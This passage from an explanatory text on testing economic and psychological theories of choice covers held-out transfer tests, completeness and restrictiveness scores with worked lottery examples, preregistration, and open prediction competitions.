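Busemeyer and Wang argue that ordinary cross-validation usually favours the most complex model when data are plentiful. As a sample grows, two random halves of it become practically identical, so whichever model fits the first half best will also predict the second half best. In Stahl's experiment, the second half of the data exposed overfitting because he had only 50 choices per person to estimate from. With thousands of choices per person and no change in behaviour, he would have learned little from the second half that he hadn't already learned from the fit.

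Busemeyer and Wang's main example uses 29 choices between risky actions. The 17 calibration problems have small to medium payoffs, and the 12 generalization problems have large ones. They simulated 2,000 answers to each problem, using a model in which people choose less consistently when the possible outcomes vary more. They then fitted three models, all of them wrong in some way. The scores below show how much worse each did than the true model, so lower is better. The calibration score includes the Akaike penalty for extra parameters.

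| Fitted model | Parameters | Small and medium payoffs (calibration) | Large payoffs (generalization) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curved utility only | 1 | 841 | 6,420 |
| Curved utility and distorted probabilities | 6 | 45 | 74,216 |
| Straight-line utility, with an effect of variability | 2 | 177 | 272 |

The six-parameter model, which resembles prospect theory, ranks first in calibration but last by a wide margin in generalization. It has no term for variability, so its softmax rule predicts increasingly decisive choices as payoffs grow. The two-parameter model is wrong about utility but accounts for variability, which matters for large payoffs. Busemeyer and Wang built that variability into the simulated people, so the example shows what the procedure can detect, not how real people choose.

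The criterion assumes that a model's parameters stay the same in both designs. This can be false even when the theory is broadly right, because a parameter such as a learning rate may depend on the task as much as on the person. Busemeyer and Wang therefore allow weaker versions of the criterion. Researchers may re-estimate some parameters in the second design, provided they re-estimate the same number for every model. Or they may estimate parameters from choices and use them to predict something else, such as how long people take to choose.

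*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) used the strict version. It estimated the weights in a utility function from four experiments involving food, then used them unchanged to predict average judgements in two experiments without food. The predictions correlated at 0.977 with people's judgements, compared with 0.988 when the weights were fitted directly to those two experiments. That is a small loss, although a correlation between averages ignores differences among people and would not fall if every prediction were too high by the same amount.

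### Measuring what a model loses in transfer

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, define three measures of how well a model works on data from somewhere else. Write $E_m(A\to B)$ for the average error of model $m$ when an analyst estimates it on sample $A$ and uses it to predict sample $B$. The measures are

$$\text{transfer error} = E_m(A\to B)$$

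$$\text{normalized transfer error} = \frac{E_m(A\to B)}{\min_k E_k(B\to B)}$$

$$\text{transfer deterioration} = \frac{E_m(A\to B)}{E_m(B\to B)}$$

where $k$ runs over all the methods under comparison, and $B\to B$ means that the analyst fits the method to sample $B$ itself.

For example, suppose a model estimated on French data misses Japanese answers by $6 on average. If both were fitted to the Japanese data, the same model would miss by $5 and its best rival by $4. The transfer error is $6, the normalized transfer error is 6/4 = 1.5, and the transfer deterioration is 6/5 = 1.2.

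The normalized measure helps in choosing between models because it accounts for some groups being harder to predict than others. Deterioration shows how much an analyst would gain by collecting data from the new group. A model that predicts every group equally badly also has a deterioration close to 1, so that value alone doesn't show that a model is good. Both ratios compare a forecast with a fit, which makes the loss from transfer look somewhat larger than comparing two forecasts would.

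### Theories against black boxes in new groups

Andrews and colleagues applied these measures to certainty equivalents, the sure amounts that people consider as good as a given lottery. They collected data on 44 groups of participants from 14 papers. They call each group a "domain", but every group did the same kind of task, valuing lotteries with two possible prizes. In the terms used here, the study tests new populations and often new problems, but not a new choice domain.

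They compared expected utility and prospect theory with two black boxes, flexible methods that contain no theory of choice. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts lotteries into bins using yes-or-no tests on their prizes and probabilities, and predicts the same value for every lottery in a bin. Kernel regression predicts from the most similar lotteries in the data.

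Within a single group, the black boxes predicted slightly better than the theories. In tenfold cross-validation, each black box beat both theories in 38 of the 44 groups. Prospect theory's error averaged 1.06 times that of the random forest, and expected utility's averaged 1.21 times.

Andrews and colleagues then estimated each method on one group and used it to predict another, for every pair of groups. The table gives the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

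| Method | Normalized transfer error | Transfer deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.04 to 2.14 | 1.00 to 1.30 |
| Prospect theory | 1.02 to 2.62 | 1.00 to 1.82 |
| Random forest | 1.02 to 6.42 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
| Kernel regression | 1.02 to 5.33 | 1.01 to 5.29 |

All four methods transfer almost perfectly in their best cases, but the black boxes do much worse than the theories in their worst cases. The random forest beat prospect theory in about 35% of pairs, but rarely by much, and in the most extreme pair its error was more than 32 times prospect theory's. Its results varied much less when Andrews and colleagues trained it on three groups instead of one.

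Overfitting to the quirks of one group doesn't explain what happened when the groups differed but the lotteries stayed the same. One of the 14 papers covered 30 countries. People in 29 of them valued the same 27 lotteries, and people in the other valued 23 of the 27. When Andrews and colleagues used only these 30 groups, the ranges of transfer error were indistinguishable across the methods. Some differences remained on the other two measures, though prospect theory and the random forest were closer than before.

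One of their examples shows why. The first group values a 50% chance of 10 at 3, and an analyst fits both expected utility and a decision tree to that one answer. A second group values the same lottery at 4. Both methods predict 3, so they miss by 1. A third group sees a new lottery, which pays 20 with a 10% chance and 10 otherwise, and values it at 11. The tree has only one bin, so it predicts 3 again, even though the lottery pays at least 10. Expected utility, with the utility curve fitted to the first answer, predicts about 10.9.

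When people differ but the lotteries don't, a theory has no advantage over a black box, because its parameters are as out of date as the black box's averages. When the lotteries differ, the theory's formula provides a way to extrapolate. Andrews and colleagues checked this explanation by predicting the ratio of the random forest's error to prospect theory's error from the lotteries alone, without anyone's answers. Their predictions had 70% less squared error than always guessing the same ratio. The random forest did worst after training on one of three groups whose lotteries all had the same pair of prizes.

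These results give both theories limited support. Both contain some structure that applies beyond the lotteries used to estimate them, but the results don't show that either describes how people think. They also don't clearly favour one theory. Expected utility has the lower upper limit on the normalized measure, while prospect theory has a slightly lower one on raw transfer error, at $15.99 against $16.41.

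Liang, a co-author of the study, calls this quality "portability". She compares it with a 2019 finding by Gechter and colleagues that structural economic models were more useful than black-box models for advising on cash-transfer programmes in new settings. She says more studies are needed to establish how widely the pattern holds.

### Hiding a whole domain

Forecasts for new people can be much more accurate than forecasts for new domains. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) reports both for Chiron, a model trained to predict what individuals do. Its average accuracy was 0.52 for new people in 25 domains that its training had covered, and 0.39 in four that it had not. Those four may have been harder, since the accuracy of GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose language model, also dropped from 0.43 to 0.37. But Chiron's lead over GPT-6 Sol shrank from about 0.10 to 0.02,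 so most of its advantage did not extend to the new domains.

*Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour* (Aguiar, 2026) comes closest to testing a whole held-out domain of choice. The data come from an earlier experiment in which 1,000 American adults each completed 26 price lists. A price list is a table in which each row offers a choice between two options on slightly different terms, and the person's answer is the row at which they switch. Aguiar sorted the lists into eight domains: known risks, ambiguous risks, compound lotteries, probability weighting, delay, buying and selling prices, losses, and sharing money with someone else.

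The forecasts came from TabFM, a Google model that predicts missing entries in tables. Google had trained it on artificial tables, and Aguiar did not train it further. TabFM predicted each person's answer in one domain from their answers in the other seven, some background information such as age and education, and 100 other people's answers to the list in question.

Aguiar set aside 800 people for training, 100 for validation and 100 for the final test. For each person, Aguiar hid one domain, chosen at random without using their answers. Aguiar fixed the whole protocol before loading the test answers and scored the 100 test participants once. TabFM predicted 50.0% of the hidden answers to within two rows, compared with 40.5% for predicting the training group's median answer. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.8 to 16.5 percentage points, so it is fairly clear that TabFM did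 better, but uncertain by how much.

A shuffling control helps explain this advantage. Aguiar randomly reassigned the visible answers to each list among participants. Every list kept the same mixture of answers, but the answers in each row of the table no longer came from one person. If TabFM had relied only on which answers were typical, this would have made little difference, but its accuracy fell to 32.0%, well below that of the median. People's choices in some domains therefore contain information about their choices in another.

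That alone does not show that one theory of value covers every domain. To get closer to such a theory, Aguiar replaced the last stage of TabFM with a simple utility rule:

$$V(r) = -\,|s(r)-\mu|$$

Here $r$ is a possible answer to a price list, $s(r)$ is the share of rows on which that answer picks the first option, and $\mu$ is the person's ideal share. The rule calculates $\mu$ from TabFM's internal summary of the person and the list, using the same weights for everyone and for all 26 lists. Under this rule, the person is most likely to give the answer whose $s(r)$ is closest to $\mu$.

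With weights estimated from all eight domains, this rule came within two rows of 65.83% of answers. When Aguiar re-estimated the weights without any answers from the target domain, accuracy fell only to 63.16%. The median's accuracy was 40.42%. The weights therefore transfer well between domains, but these figures come from an easier test than the 50.0% above. Aguiar used the 800 training participants and hid only one list at a time, so TabFM's input often included the same person's answers to other lists in the target domain.

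| What Aguiar hid | Participants | Within two rows | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list; rule estimated on all domains | 800 training | 65.83% | 40.42% |
| One list; rule estimated without the target domain | 800 training | 63.16% | 40.42% |
| The person's answers in a whole domain | 100 test | 50.0% | 40.5% |
| Everyone's answers in a whole domain | 100 validation | 32.4% | 28.1% |

The last row of the table shows how much the other people's answers matter. In the first three tests, TabFM could learn from 100 other participants how answers to the target list relate to answers elsewhere. In an exploratory test, Aguiar removed everyone's answers in the target domain. TabFM's average error, as a share of the possible range, was then 0.277, barely better than the 0.281 from a median pooled across the other lists. In the final test, where TabFM had the other people's answers, its error was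 17% lower than the median's. The main result therefore concerns predicting new people's choices in a familiar domain from their choices elsewhere, not predicting a kind of choice that nobody has yet been observed making.

Utility in Aguiar's rule depends on how close an answer is to an ideal that TabFM has helped to predict, whereas in expected utility or prospect theory it depends on what a person gets. Any forecast can take the form of Aguiar's rule if the modeller treats the predicted answer as the ideal. The rule does use the same weights in every domain, a restriction that could have made it fail. But it doesn't assign a value to money, delay or fairness. Aguiar acknowledges that predicting choices from new menus would require a further model that values the options in each row.

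Standard theories did not fill this gap. Aguiar trained a small add-on to TabFM on simulated people who followed familiar models of loss aversion, probability weighting, impatience and dislike of inequality. Even after a correction based on real people's typical answers, the average error on the validation group was 0.237, against 0.222 for the median. The theories might do better if the simulations used different assumptions about how parameters vary among people.

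### Matching the hold-out to the claim

The hold-out should be as broad as the claim. If a theory is supposed to work for new people facing new problems, the researcher should hold out both and score only the new people's answers to the new problems. Otherwise, the researcher may have already fitted the model to the same person's other choices or to other people's answers to the same problem.

The number of separate units matters too. Thousands of answers from 44 groups still provide only 44 groups for judging how well a model will predict the next one. If a new group resembles a random draw from the same source, Andrews and colleagues can guarantee at least an 81% chance that the error for that group will fall within the ranges they report. The guarantee drops to 65% when they treat each of the 14 papers as a unit instead.

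| Claim | What to hold out | What the modeller must not use |
|---|---|---|
| These parameters describe this person | The person's later choices | Any of those choices when estimating the parameters |
| These parameters are typical of this group | Whole people | Any answer from those people |
| This formula describes choices of this kind | Whole problems, preferably with payoffs or probabilities outside the old range | Anyone's answers to those problems |
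| These parameters hold in other populations | A whole country, age group or other population | Any answer from that population |
| A person's values carry over to another kind of choice | That person's answers in a whole choice domain | Any of those answers; for a domain that is new to everyone, other people's answers in it too |
| The theory predicts the effect of a new policy | All choices made after the change | Any results from after the change, including pilot schemes |

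## Scoring a forecast against a baseline and a ceiling

After setting the test choices aside, a researcher can measure how far a model's predictions are from what people did. That error is hard to judge by itself, because some behaviour is much easier to predict than other behaviour.

### Why raw accuracy misleads

An accuracy figure means little until we know how accurate anyone could be with the same information. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) explains this by comparing two methods that are each right 55% of the time. That accuracy is strikingly good for predicting whether a share will rise or fall from past share prices, but terrible for predicting the Earth's movement from the positions and masses of the sun and planets.

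They also asked people online to imitate a fair coin by writing strings of eight heads and tails, and collected about 22,000 usable strings. The task was to predict the eighth entry from the first seven. Always giving heads a 50% chance produces an average squared error of 0.25. A model in which people become more likely to write tails after a run of heads reduces the error to 0.2492. Measured against a perfect score of zero, this is an improvement of about 0.3%, and the model looks worthless. But people who are trying to be random are hard to predict, and the best method the researchers found only reduced the error to 0.2441. The model therefore made about 14% of the improvement that seems possible. That is still poor, but the remaining gap shows that there is more of a pattern for a theorist to find.

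Raw error can also make a model look better on one set of problems than on another when it isn't. In the same study, a model of strategic thinking predicted the wrong move in 49% of cases in one set of games and 44% in another. The first set was harder for any method to predict, with a lowest achievable error rate of about 41%, compared with about 34% for the second. The model achieved 68% of the possible improvement over random guessing in the first set and 67% in the second.

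Open competitions can rank their entries by raw error, because every entrant predicts the same choices. Comparing results across experiments requires a common scale.

### Baseline, ceiling and completeness

Completeness provides that scale. It is the share of the gap between a baseline and a ceiling that a model closes on held-out data:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{baseline}} - E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{baseline}} - E_{\text{ceiling}}}$$

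Each $E$ is an average prediction error. The baseline is a prediction that uses no theory of behaviour, such as a random guess. The ceiling is the best accuracy any predictor could reach from the same information, so $E_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the lowest possible error. A model scores 0 if it predicts only as well as the baseline and 1 if it reaches the ceiling. A negative score means the model predicted worse than the baseline.

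Researchers can't observe the ceiling directly, so they usually estimate it with the kind of lookup table described earlier. This works only if many people answered each problem. Fudenberg and colleagues' lookup table had to cover 128 possible strings of seven heads and tails. When they gave it only a tenth of the data, its error was 0.2592, worse than always saying 50%. A modeller who mistook this for the ceiling would conclude that nobody can predict the strings at all.

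The ceiling also depends on the predictor's inputs. If the only inputs are a lottery's prizes and probabilities, the prediction is the same for everyone, so it will be wrong for some people whenever they disagree. In data on how people value lotteries, the lookup table's squared error was about 66. It was about 55, on a somewhat different test set, when the researchers first sorted people into three groups using each person's answers to five lotteries. So when completeness is near 1, a better formula with the same inputs would hardly help, but adding other inputs might still improve the predictions.

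### One lottery, worked through

Those lottery data come from a 2003 experiment in Zurich, which Adrian Bruhin, Helga Fehr-Duda and Thomas Epper published in 2010. One of the lotteries paid 20 Swiss francs with probability 0.95 and nothing otherwise. Each of 179 people chose between this lottery and each sure amount on a list, which revealed their certainty equivalent. The certainty equivalents ranged from 1 to 20 francs, with a mean of 15.16 and a standard deviation of 4.26.

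Einsiedler uses the midpoint between the two prizes, 10 francs, as the baseline, because even someone who knows nothing about behaviour knows that answers must lie between 0 and 20. The expected value is 0.95 × 20 = 19 francs.

For expected utility with the curve $u(x)=x^{0.7}$, the certainty equivalent $c$ is the sure amount that has the same utility as the lottery:

$$c^{0.7} = 0.95 \times 20^{0.7}, \qquad c = 20 \times 0.95^{1/0.7} \approx 18.6$$

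The exponent 0.7 is the centre of the range that Einsiedler takes from earlier studies.

Prospect theory also needs a weighting function. Bruhin and his colleagues used one with two parameters:

$$w(p) = \frac{\eta\,p^{\gamma}}{\eta\,p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}}$$

As before, $\gamma$ sets the distortion, and $\eta$ raises or lowers the whole curve. They had also run the experiment on a different group in Zurich in 2006 and sorted its members into two types. About 22% of people hardly distorted probabilities ($a=0.99$, $\gamma=0.95$, $\eta=0.91$, where $a$ is the exponent of the value function). The other 78% distorted them a lot ($a=0.90$, $\gamma=0.43$, $\eta=0.86$).

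For the larger group, $0.95^{0.43}=0.978$ and $0.05^{0.43}=0.276$, so

$$w(0.95) = \frac{0.86 \times 0.978}{0.86 \times 0.978 + 0.276} \approx 0.753, \qquad c = 20 \times 0.753^{1/0.90} \approx 14.6$$

These people treat a 95% chance as if it were about 75%. The same steps for the smaller group give a weight of 0.937 and a certainty equivalent of 18.7 francs. The predicted average is 0.22 × 18.7 + 0.78 × 14.6, or about 15.5 francs.

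People's answers scatter around their mean of 15.16, which adds 4.26², or about 18, to the average squared error of every method, including the best one. This amount cancels when we subtract one error from another. To get a prediction's completeness, we can therefore divide its squared distance from the mean by the baseline's squared distance, 26.6, and subtract the result from 1.

| Prediction | Francs | Distance from the mean | Squared | Completeness |
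|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint (baseline) | 10.0 | −5.16 | 26.6 | 0 |
| Expected value | 19.0 | 3.84 | 14.7 | 0.45 |
| Expected utility, exponent 0.7 | 18.6 | 3.43 | 11.7 | 0.56 |
| Prospect theory, two types from 2006 | 15.5 | 0.34 | 0.1 | over 0.99 |
| Mean answer (ceiling) | 15.16 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Prospect theory's prediction is very close, but one lottery isn't enough to judge the theory. Expected utility can match the mean of 15.16 francs exactly if we choose an exponent of about 0.185 after seeing the result. But the same exponent implies that people would swap a 50% chance of 20 francs for about half a franc, which is absurd. A theory has to use the same parameters for every lottery, so testing it takes many lotteries with different prizes and probabilities. This lottery also favors prospect theory, which was designed partly to explain why people undervalue nearly certain gains. The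 data also can't distinguish a completeness of 0.99 from 1, because with 179 people the mean has a standard error of about 0.32 francs, roughly the distance by which prospect theory missed.

The prediction of 15.5 is an average of 14.6 and 18.7, both of which are farther from the mean. If we score them separately and average the squared errors, completeness drops to 0.89. The choice between scoring an average prediction and averaging the scores of separate predictions matters a great deal in Einsiedler's results.

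### How many observations a model is worth

Another way of scoring models doesn't require a baseline. In *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations*, Erev, Roth and colleagues (2007) score a model by how many other people a forecaster would have to observe before their average behaviour predicted a new person's behaviour as well as the model does. They call this the model's equivalent number of observations.

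With squared error, the calculation for one lottery is simple. If people's answers have variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $n$ answers has an expected squared distance from the true mean of $\sigma^2/n$. If the model's squared distance is $b^2$, the two are equally good when

$$n = \frac{\sigma^2}{b^2}$$

For the Zurich lottery, $\sigma^2$ is about 18.1. Expected value is worth 18.1/14.7 = 1.2 observations and expected utility about 1.5, so we would expect asking two people what the lottery is worth to them to predict a third person's answer better than either theory. Prospect theory is worth about 150 observations, but that number is very unreliable because the distance between the theory's prediction and the mean is so close to the standard error.

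The 2007 study applied the measure to 40 randomly generated two-player games in which raising one player's chance of winning lowered the other's. Each pair played one game 500 times. The researchers estimated the learning models on one sample of games and used them to predict another. They also tested equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, in which neither player could gain by switching strategy. For the first 100 rounds, equilibrium was worth less than one pair, meaning that watching a single other pair play the game gave a better prediction. Simple reinforcement learning models were worth just over 37 pairs. For the last 100 rounds, equilibrium was worth between one and two pairs, and every other model was worth more than ten.

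Enough data would reject all of these models as exact descriptions of behaviour. The measure is useful because it shows how well a false theory approximates behaviour, in units anyone can understand. Forecasters can also use it to combine a model with data. When the number of people observed equals the model's equivalent number, the model's prediction and the observed average deserve equal weight.

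However, the number of observations a model is worth depends on how much people differ. When their answers vary more, each one predicts the next less well, so a model that misses the mean by the same amount is worth more observations. *Optimal selection of sample-size dependent common subsets of covariates for multi-task regression* (2020) extends the idea to two models that both have to be estimated from data, comparing how many observations one needs to predict as well as the other does with a given number.

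### How much behaviour a theory rules out

Like a good fit, high completeness may only reflect a model's flexibility. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a measure in 1991 that deducts points for flexibility:

$$\text{Selten's measure} = \text{hit rate} - \text{area}$$

The hit rate is the share of actual observations that the theory allows, and the area is the share of all possible observations that it allows.

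In the earlier pair of choices between 3 and 4, expected utility theory allows two of the four possible answer patterns, so its area is 0.5. Prospect theory's area is 0.75 if $\gamma$ is at most 1, and 1 if $\gamma$ can take any value. Suppose 60 out of 100 people give answers that fit expected utility, 35 show the Allais-type pattern and 5 show the reverse. Expected utility scores 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10, and prospect theory with $\gamma$ at most 1 scores 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.20. With any $\gamma$ allowed, prospect theory fits everyone but scores 1 − 1 = 0.

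The measure works less well when people answer with amounts. Suppose they value two lotteries on a scale from 0 to 1, so that each person's answers are a point in a square. The theory that each person values the two lotteries equally, at whatever level, allows only the points on a diagonal line. A line has no area, so the theory's penalty is zero. The penalty is also zero for a theory that predicts exactly 0.5 for both lotteries, although that theory is much more specific. Both theories would also have a hit rate close to zero, since few people give answers that fit exactly.

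Another problem, Liang points out, is that two theories can have the same area when only one of them describes a clear regularity. A theory that people value the second lottery more than the first allows half of the possible answers. A theory that divides the square into a grid and allows an arbitrary half of the cells also allows half, but it describes no clear regularity.

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, measure approximate fit instead. They generate random behaviour, fit the model to it as closely as possible, and compare the remaining error with that of a baseline. Restrictiveness is the average of this ratio:

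$$r = \mathbb{E}_f\left[\frac{\min_\theta d(f_\theta, f)}{d(f_{\text{baseline}}, f)}\right]$$

Here $f$ is a randomly generated set of answers, $f_\theta$ is the model's prediction with parameters $\theta$, and $d$ is the average squared difference between two sets of answers. Restrictiveness is 0 for a model that can reproduce any behaviour and 1 for a model that fits random behaviour no better than the baseline.

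This measure separates the theories in the square. If the baseline is 0.5 for both lotteries and every point in the square is equally likely, the theory that people value both lotteries equally has a restrictiveness of 0.5, and the theory that they value the second one more has a restrictiveness of 0.25. A theory that allows only the white squares of a fine chessboard has a restrictiveness close to 0, because every point is near a white square.

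Fudenberg and colleagues then tested prospect theory on the Zurich lotteries, with expected value as the baseline. They generated 100 sets of random answers, keeping each answer between the two prizes and never giving a plainly worse lottery a higher value. Subtracting restrictiveness from 1 gives the model's average completeness on the random answers. The table shows this next to its completeness on the real ones.

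| Free parameters | Real answers | Restrictiveness | Random answers | Real minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory: $a$, $\gamma$, $\eta$ | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Prospect theory: $a$, $\gamma$ | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Prospect theory: $\gamma$, $\eta$ | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Expected utility: $a$ | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

The full version of prospect theory closes 95% of the gap for real people's answers, but it also closes 71% of the gap for randomly generated answers, so much of its fit comes from flexibility. The version without curved utility looks better, because it loses only 0.04 of completeness and is much more restrictive. It has the same number of parameters as the version with $a$ and $\gamma$, so counting parameters would not have revealed the difference between them. Expected utility is restrictive, but it fits the real answers no better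 than the random ones.

The last column combines the two measures in one of the ways Fudenberg and colleagues suggest, which resembles Selten's subtraction. The result depends on how the random answers are generated, and small changes to their method moved prospect theory's restrictiveness to anywhere between 0.17 and 0.41. It also depends on the lotteries. With three possible prizes instead of two, restrictiveness was 0.50, so a good fit to those lotteries would be stronger evidence for the theory.

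### Three theories on 25 lotteries

Einsiedler scored prospect theory, expected utility and disappointment aversion on the 25 Zurich lotteries that involved only gains. The data contain 4,459 answers from the 179 people. For the "fitted" scores, she estimated each theory's parameters from the answers of nine tenths of the people and predicted the answers of the rest. For the other two scores, she drew 1,000 sets of parameters without using the experiment's answers, scored the predictions from each set and averaged the results. For one score she drew the parameters from ranges based on earlier studies, and for the other she drew them uniformly from all allowed values.

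| Theory | Fitted | Drawn from earlier studies | Drawn uniformly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 0.972 | 0.641 | −0.495 |
| Expected utility | 0.616 | 0.521 | −0.209 |
| Disappointment aversion | 0.626 | 0.020 | −0.827 |

Expected value, which has no parameters to fit or draw, scores 0.493, so expected utility with parameters from earlier studies is hardly better than assuming that people care only about the average payout. Prospect theory does better than both, but its forecasts are still far from the ceiling. Einsiedler's errors imply that a randomly drawn version of prospect theory is as informative as between two and three people's answers, and a version of expected utility as informative as just under two.

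The fitted scores depend heavily on the baseline. If we replace the midpoint with expected value, prospect theory's completeness barely changes, from 0.97 to 0.95, but expected utility's falls from 0.62 to 0.24. Expected utility's predictions are the same, but the new baseline is a much better forecast than the midpoint, so there is less room to improve on it.

With uniformly drawn parameters, all three theories do worse than the midpoint, but this doesn't mean that their formulas predict in the wrong direction. If we average prospect theory's 1,000 predictions for each lottery before scoring them, its completeness rises from −0.495 to 0.811. The individual predictions are widely scattered, and squared error gives the extreme ones a lot of weight. A forecaster who is unsure of the parameters and wants to predict the average answer should therefore submit the average prediction, which under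 squared error never scores worse than the individual predictions do on average.

The scatter is less of a fault if the parameters are supposed to describe real differences among people. Einsiedler tested this reading with the continuous ranked probability score, which compares a whole predicted distribution with each person's answer. The score is the average distance between the predictions and the answer, minus half the average distance between two predictions, so a forecast isn't penalised for spread that people actually show. The baseline is now an even spread of answers between the two prizes. On this score, prospect theory with uniformly drawn parameters has a completeness of 0.700, while the single best-fitting version has only 0.287. A set of predictions can therefore describe the variation among people well even if it predicts the average person's answer very poorly.

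### What the restrictiveness figures add

Einsiedler measures restrictiveness in two parts. The first is how badly the formula alone fits random answers when its parameters can vary freely. Prospect theory scores 0.140, disappointment aversion 0.281 and expected utility 0.336. These numbers aren't comparable with the 0.29 above, because Einsiedler allows random answers that give a better lottery a lower value than a worse one, and divides by the worst possible rule's error instead of a baseline's.

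The other part measures how much the parameter values narrow down the predictions that the formula can make. With $r_f$ for the formula and $r_p$ for the parameters, the total is

$$r = 1 - (1-r_f)(1-r_p)$$

For prospect theory with parameters from earlier studies, $r_p$ is 0.949, so the total is 1 − 0.860 × 0.051 = 0.956. Disappointment aversion also scores 0.956, and expected utility scores 0.877.

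These figures help to rule out flexibility as the explanation for prospect theory's lead. Its formula is the most flexible of the three, which could have produced its high fitted score. But once earlier studies supply the parameters, it excludes at least as much behaviour as its rivals and still predicts best. The comparison with expected utility depends on how one weights the formula against the parameters, although expected utility comes out as more restrictive only if the formula counts at least five times as much. Disappointment aversion shows that a theory can rule out a lot of behaviour and still be wrong about what people do.

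The parameters from earlier studies aren't completely independent of the answers they predict. Most come from a meta-analysis of 812 estimates from 166 papers, and Einsiedler discloses that one of those papers is the report of the Zurich experiment. She considers its influence on the averages small, which is plausible, but recalculating the ranges without it would give a cleaner test.

Losses caused a bigger problem. The same people also valued 25 lotteries in which they could lose money. Prospect theory had a completeness of 0.980 when fitted to those answers, but −0.293 with parameters based on earlier estimates for losses. Expected utility and disappointment aversion, also with parameters based on earlier estimates, scored −0.508 and −2.043. Averaged over gains and losses, prospect theory with these parameters scored 0.174, well below expected value's 0.439.

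Einsiedler traces the failure mainly to the two largest lotteries. Participants became more risk-averse as the stakes rose, a pattern a simple power curve can't fit. The best fit therefore needed an exponent of 1.40. Under the range based on earlier studies, a higher exponent had only about a 2% chance.

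## Fixing forecasts in advance: preregistration and open competitions

Einsiedler reported that prospect theory failed on the Zurich losses. A less candid author could have widened the range of exponents or dropped the two largest lotteries, and readers would have seen only a success. Preregistration makes such changes visible, because researchers publish a dated record of their hypotheses, models and analyses before they see the data. An open competition goes further, because other people supply the rival models and no entrant can see the outcomes.

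### What a registration has to contain

Suppose a researcher tests prospect theory on the choice of bonus described earlier, with 100 staff who got nothing last year and 100 who got 1,000. With the parameters used before, the theory predicts that 23% of the first group and 88% of the second will toss the coin. Instead, 45% and 60% do. The average squared error is 0.063, about ten times the error from predicting 50% for both groups.

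That is a clear failure only if the registration settled seven things. For each one, the table shows what the researcher could do after seeing the results if the registration had left it open.

| What to register | How to explain the failure away if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Model code | "Softmax with $\beta=10$" doesn't give the unit of money. Entering the bonuses in tens of thousands instead of thousands changes the forecast to 46% and 57%. |
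| Parameter values, or priors over them | Another published set of parameters gives 31% and 68%, which is much closer. |
| Exclusions | Dropping everyone who answered within ten seconds removes 25 people from each group. If 20 of them tossed the coin in the first group and 5 in the second, the shares become 33% and 73%, and the theory now beats the 50% prediction. |
| Hold-out | The staff work at four branches. The forecast did well at one, so the researcher calls the other three a pilot study. |
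| Scoring rule | More people tossed the coin in the second group than in the first, as predicted, so the researcher scores only the direction. |
| Rival models | Expected utility with a flattening curve and no response rule predicts that nobody will toss the coin. Its error is 0.28, so prospect theory wins easily. |
| The result that counts as failure | The researcher writes that the data are broadly consistent with prospect theory, although other factors also matter. |

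Some of these excuses could be true. People do answer carelessly, and parameters estimated from graduate students may not suit a firm's staff. After registering, a researcher can still make changes for such reasons, reporting the registered score first and labeling everything else as exploration that still needs a test on new data.

The date on a registration matters more when the experiment has not yet been run, because it shows that the prediction came before the results. When the data already exist, as they did for Aguiar's test, readers have to trust that the researchers had not looked at them before making the prediction.

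### Whether registration changes results

The best-known evidence comes from medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked at large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when registering outcomes in advance had become standard, only 2 did. Other things also changed over those decades, including the treatments comparison groups received.

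*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared ordinary psychology papers with registered reports, a format in which a journal reviews the plan and accepts the paper before the researchers collect data. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of 152 ordinary papers but only 44% of 71 registered reports. The whole gap can't be attributed to registration alone, because registered reports are also published whatever they find, and researchers may choose the format for hypotheses they doubt.

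The amount of detail seems to matter. Brodeur and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, examined nearly 16,000 test statistics from randomised trials in economics. They found no sign that registration alone reduced selective reporting, but found less of it when researchers had also filed a detailed analysis plan. These studies all count significant results rather than measure how well formal models forecast. They make it plausible that full registration would lower the success rate of theories of value, but they don't show by how much.

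Szollosi and colleagues (2020) object in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* that preregistration does not improve a poor theory. If the link between a theory and a hypothesis is weak, even a careful test of the hypothesis provides little evidence about the theory, however early the researcher wrote the hypothesis down. Oberauer and Lewandowsky describe this problem in much of psychology. A researcher could register the prediction that "people will avoid risk when they feel secure", find that they do, and still learn almost nothing about why.

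Preregistering working code forces a theory's supporters to fill every gap that a verbal hypothesis can leave open, including the reference point and the scale of the response rule, because the program has to turn each problem into a number. If two supporters of the same theory fill the gaps differently and get opposite forecasts, their programs show that the theory was vague. Registration can't repair such a theory, but it can record which version was tested, so that a success or failure can be attributed to that version.

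### Letting other people build the rivals

Preregistration still leaves one researcher in charge of every model in the comparison. Even an honest researcher may spend years on a favourite model and only an afternoon on its rivals. Erev and colleagues raise the further worry that researchers are more likely to write a paper comparing models if the results support their own.

An open competition deals with both problems. The organisers run one experiment, publish the results and challenge anyone to predict the results of a second experiment, which uses different problems of the same kind. Each entry is a program with fixed parameters, and the organisers score every entry with the same formula.

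Ido Erev, Eyal Ert and Alvin Roth ran three such competitions in 2008 and published the results in 2010. Each used 60 problems for estimation and 60 new ones for the test, all choices between a sure amount and a gamble with two possible payoffs. In one competition, students read the payoffs and probabilities. In another, they sampled from two decks of cards, then made one choice between them. In the third, they pressed two unlabelled buttons 100 times and saw what each press paid. The organisers ran the test sessions in May but didn't look at the results until the day after the September deadline.

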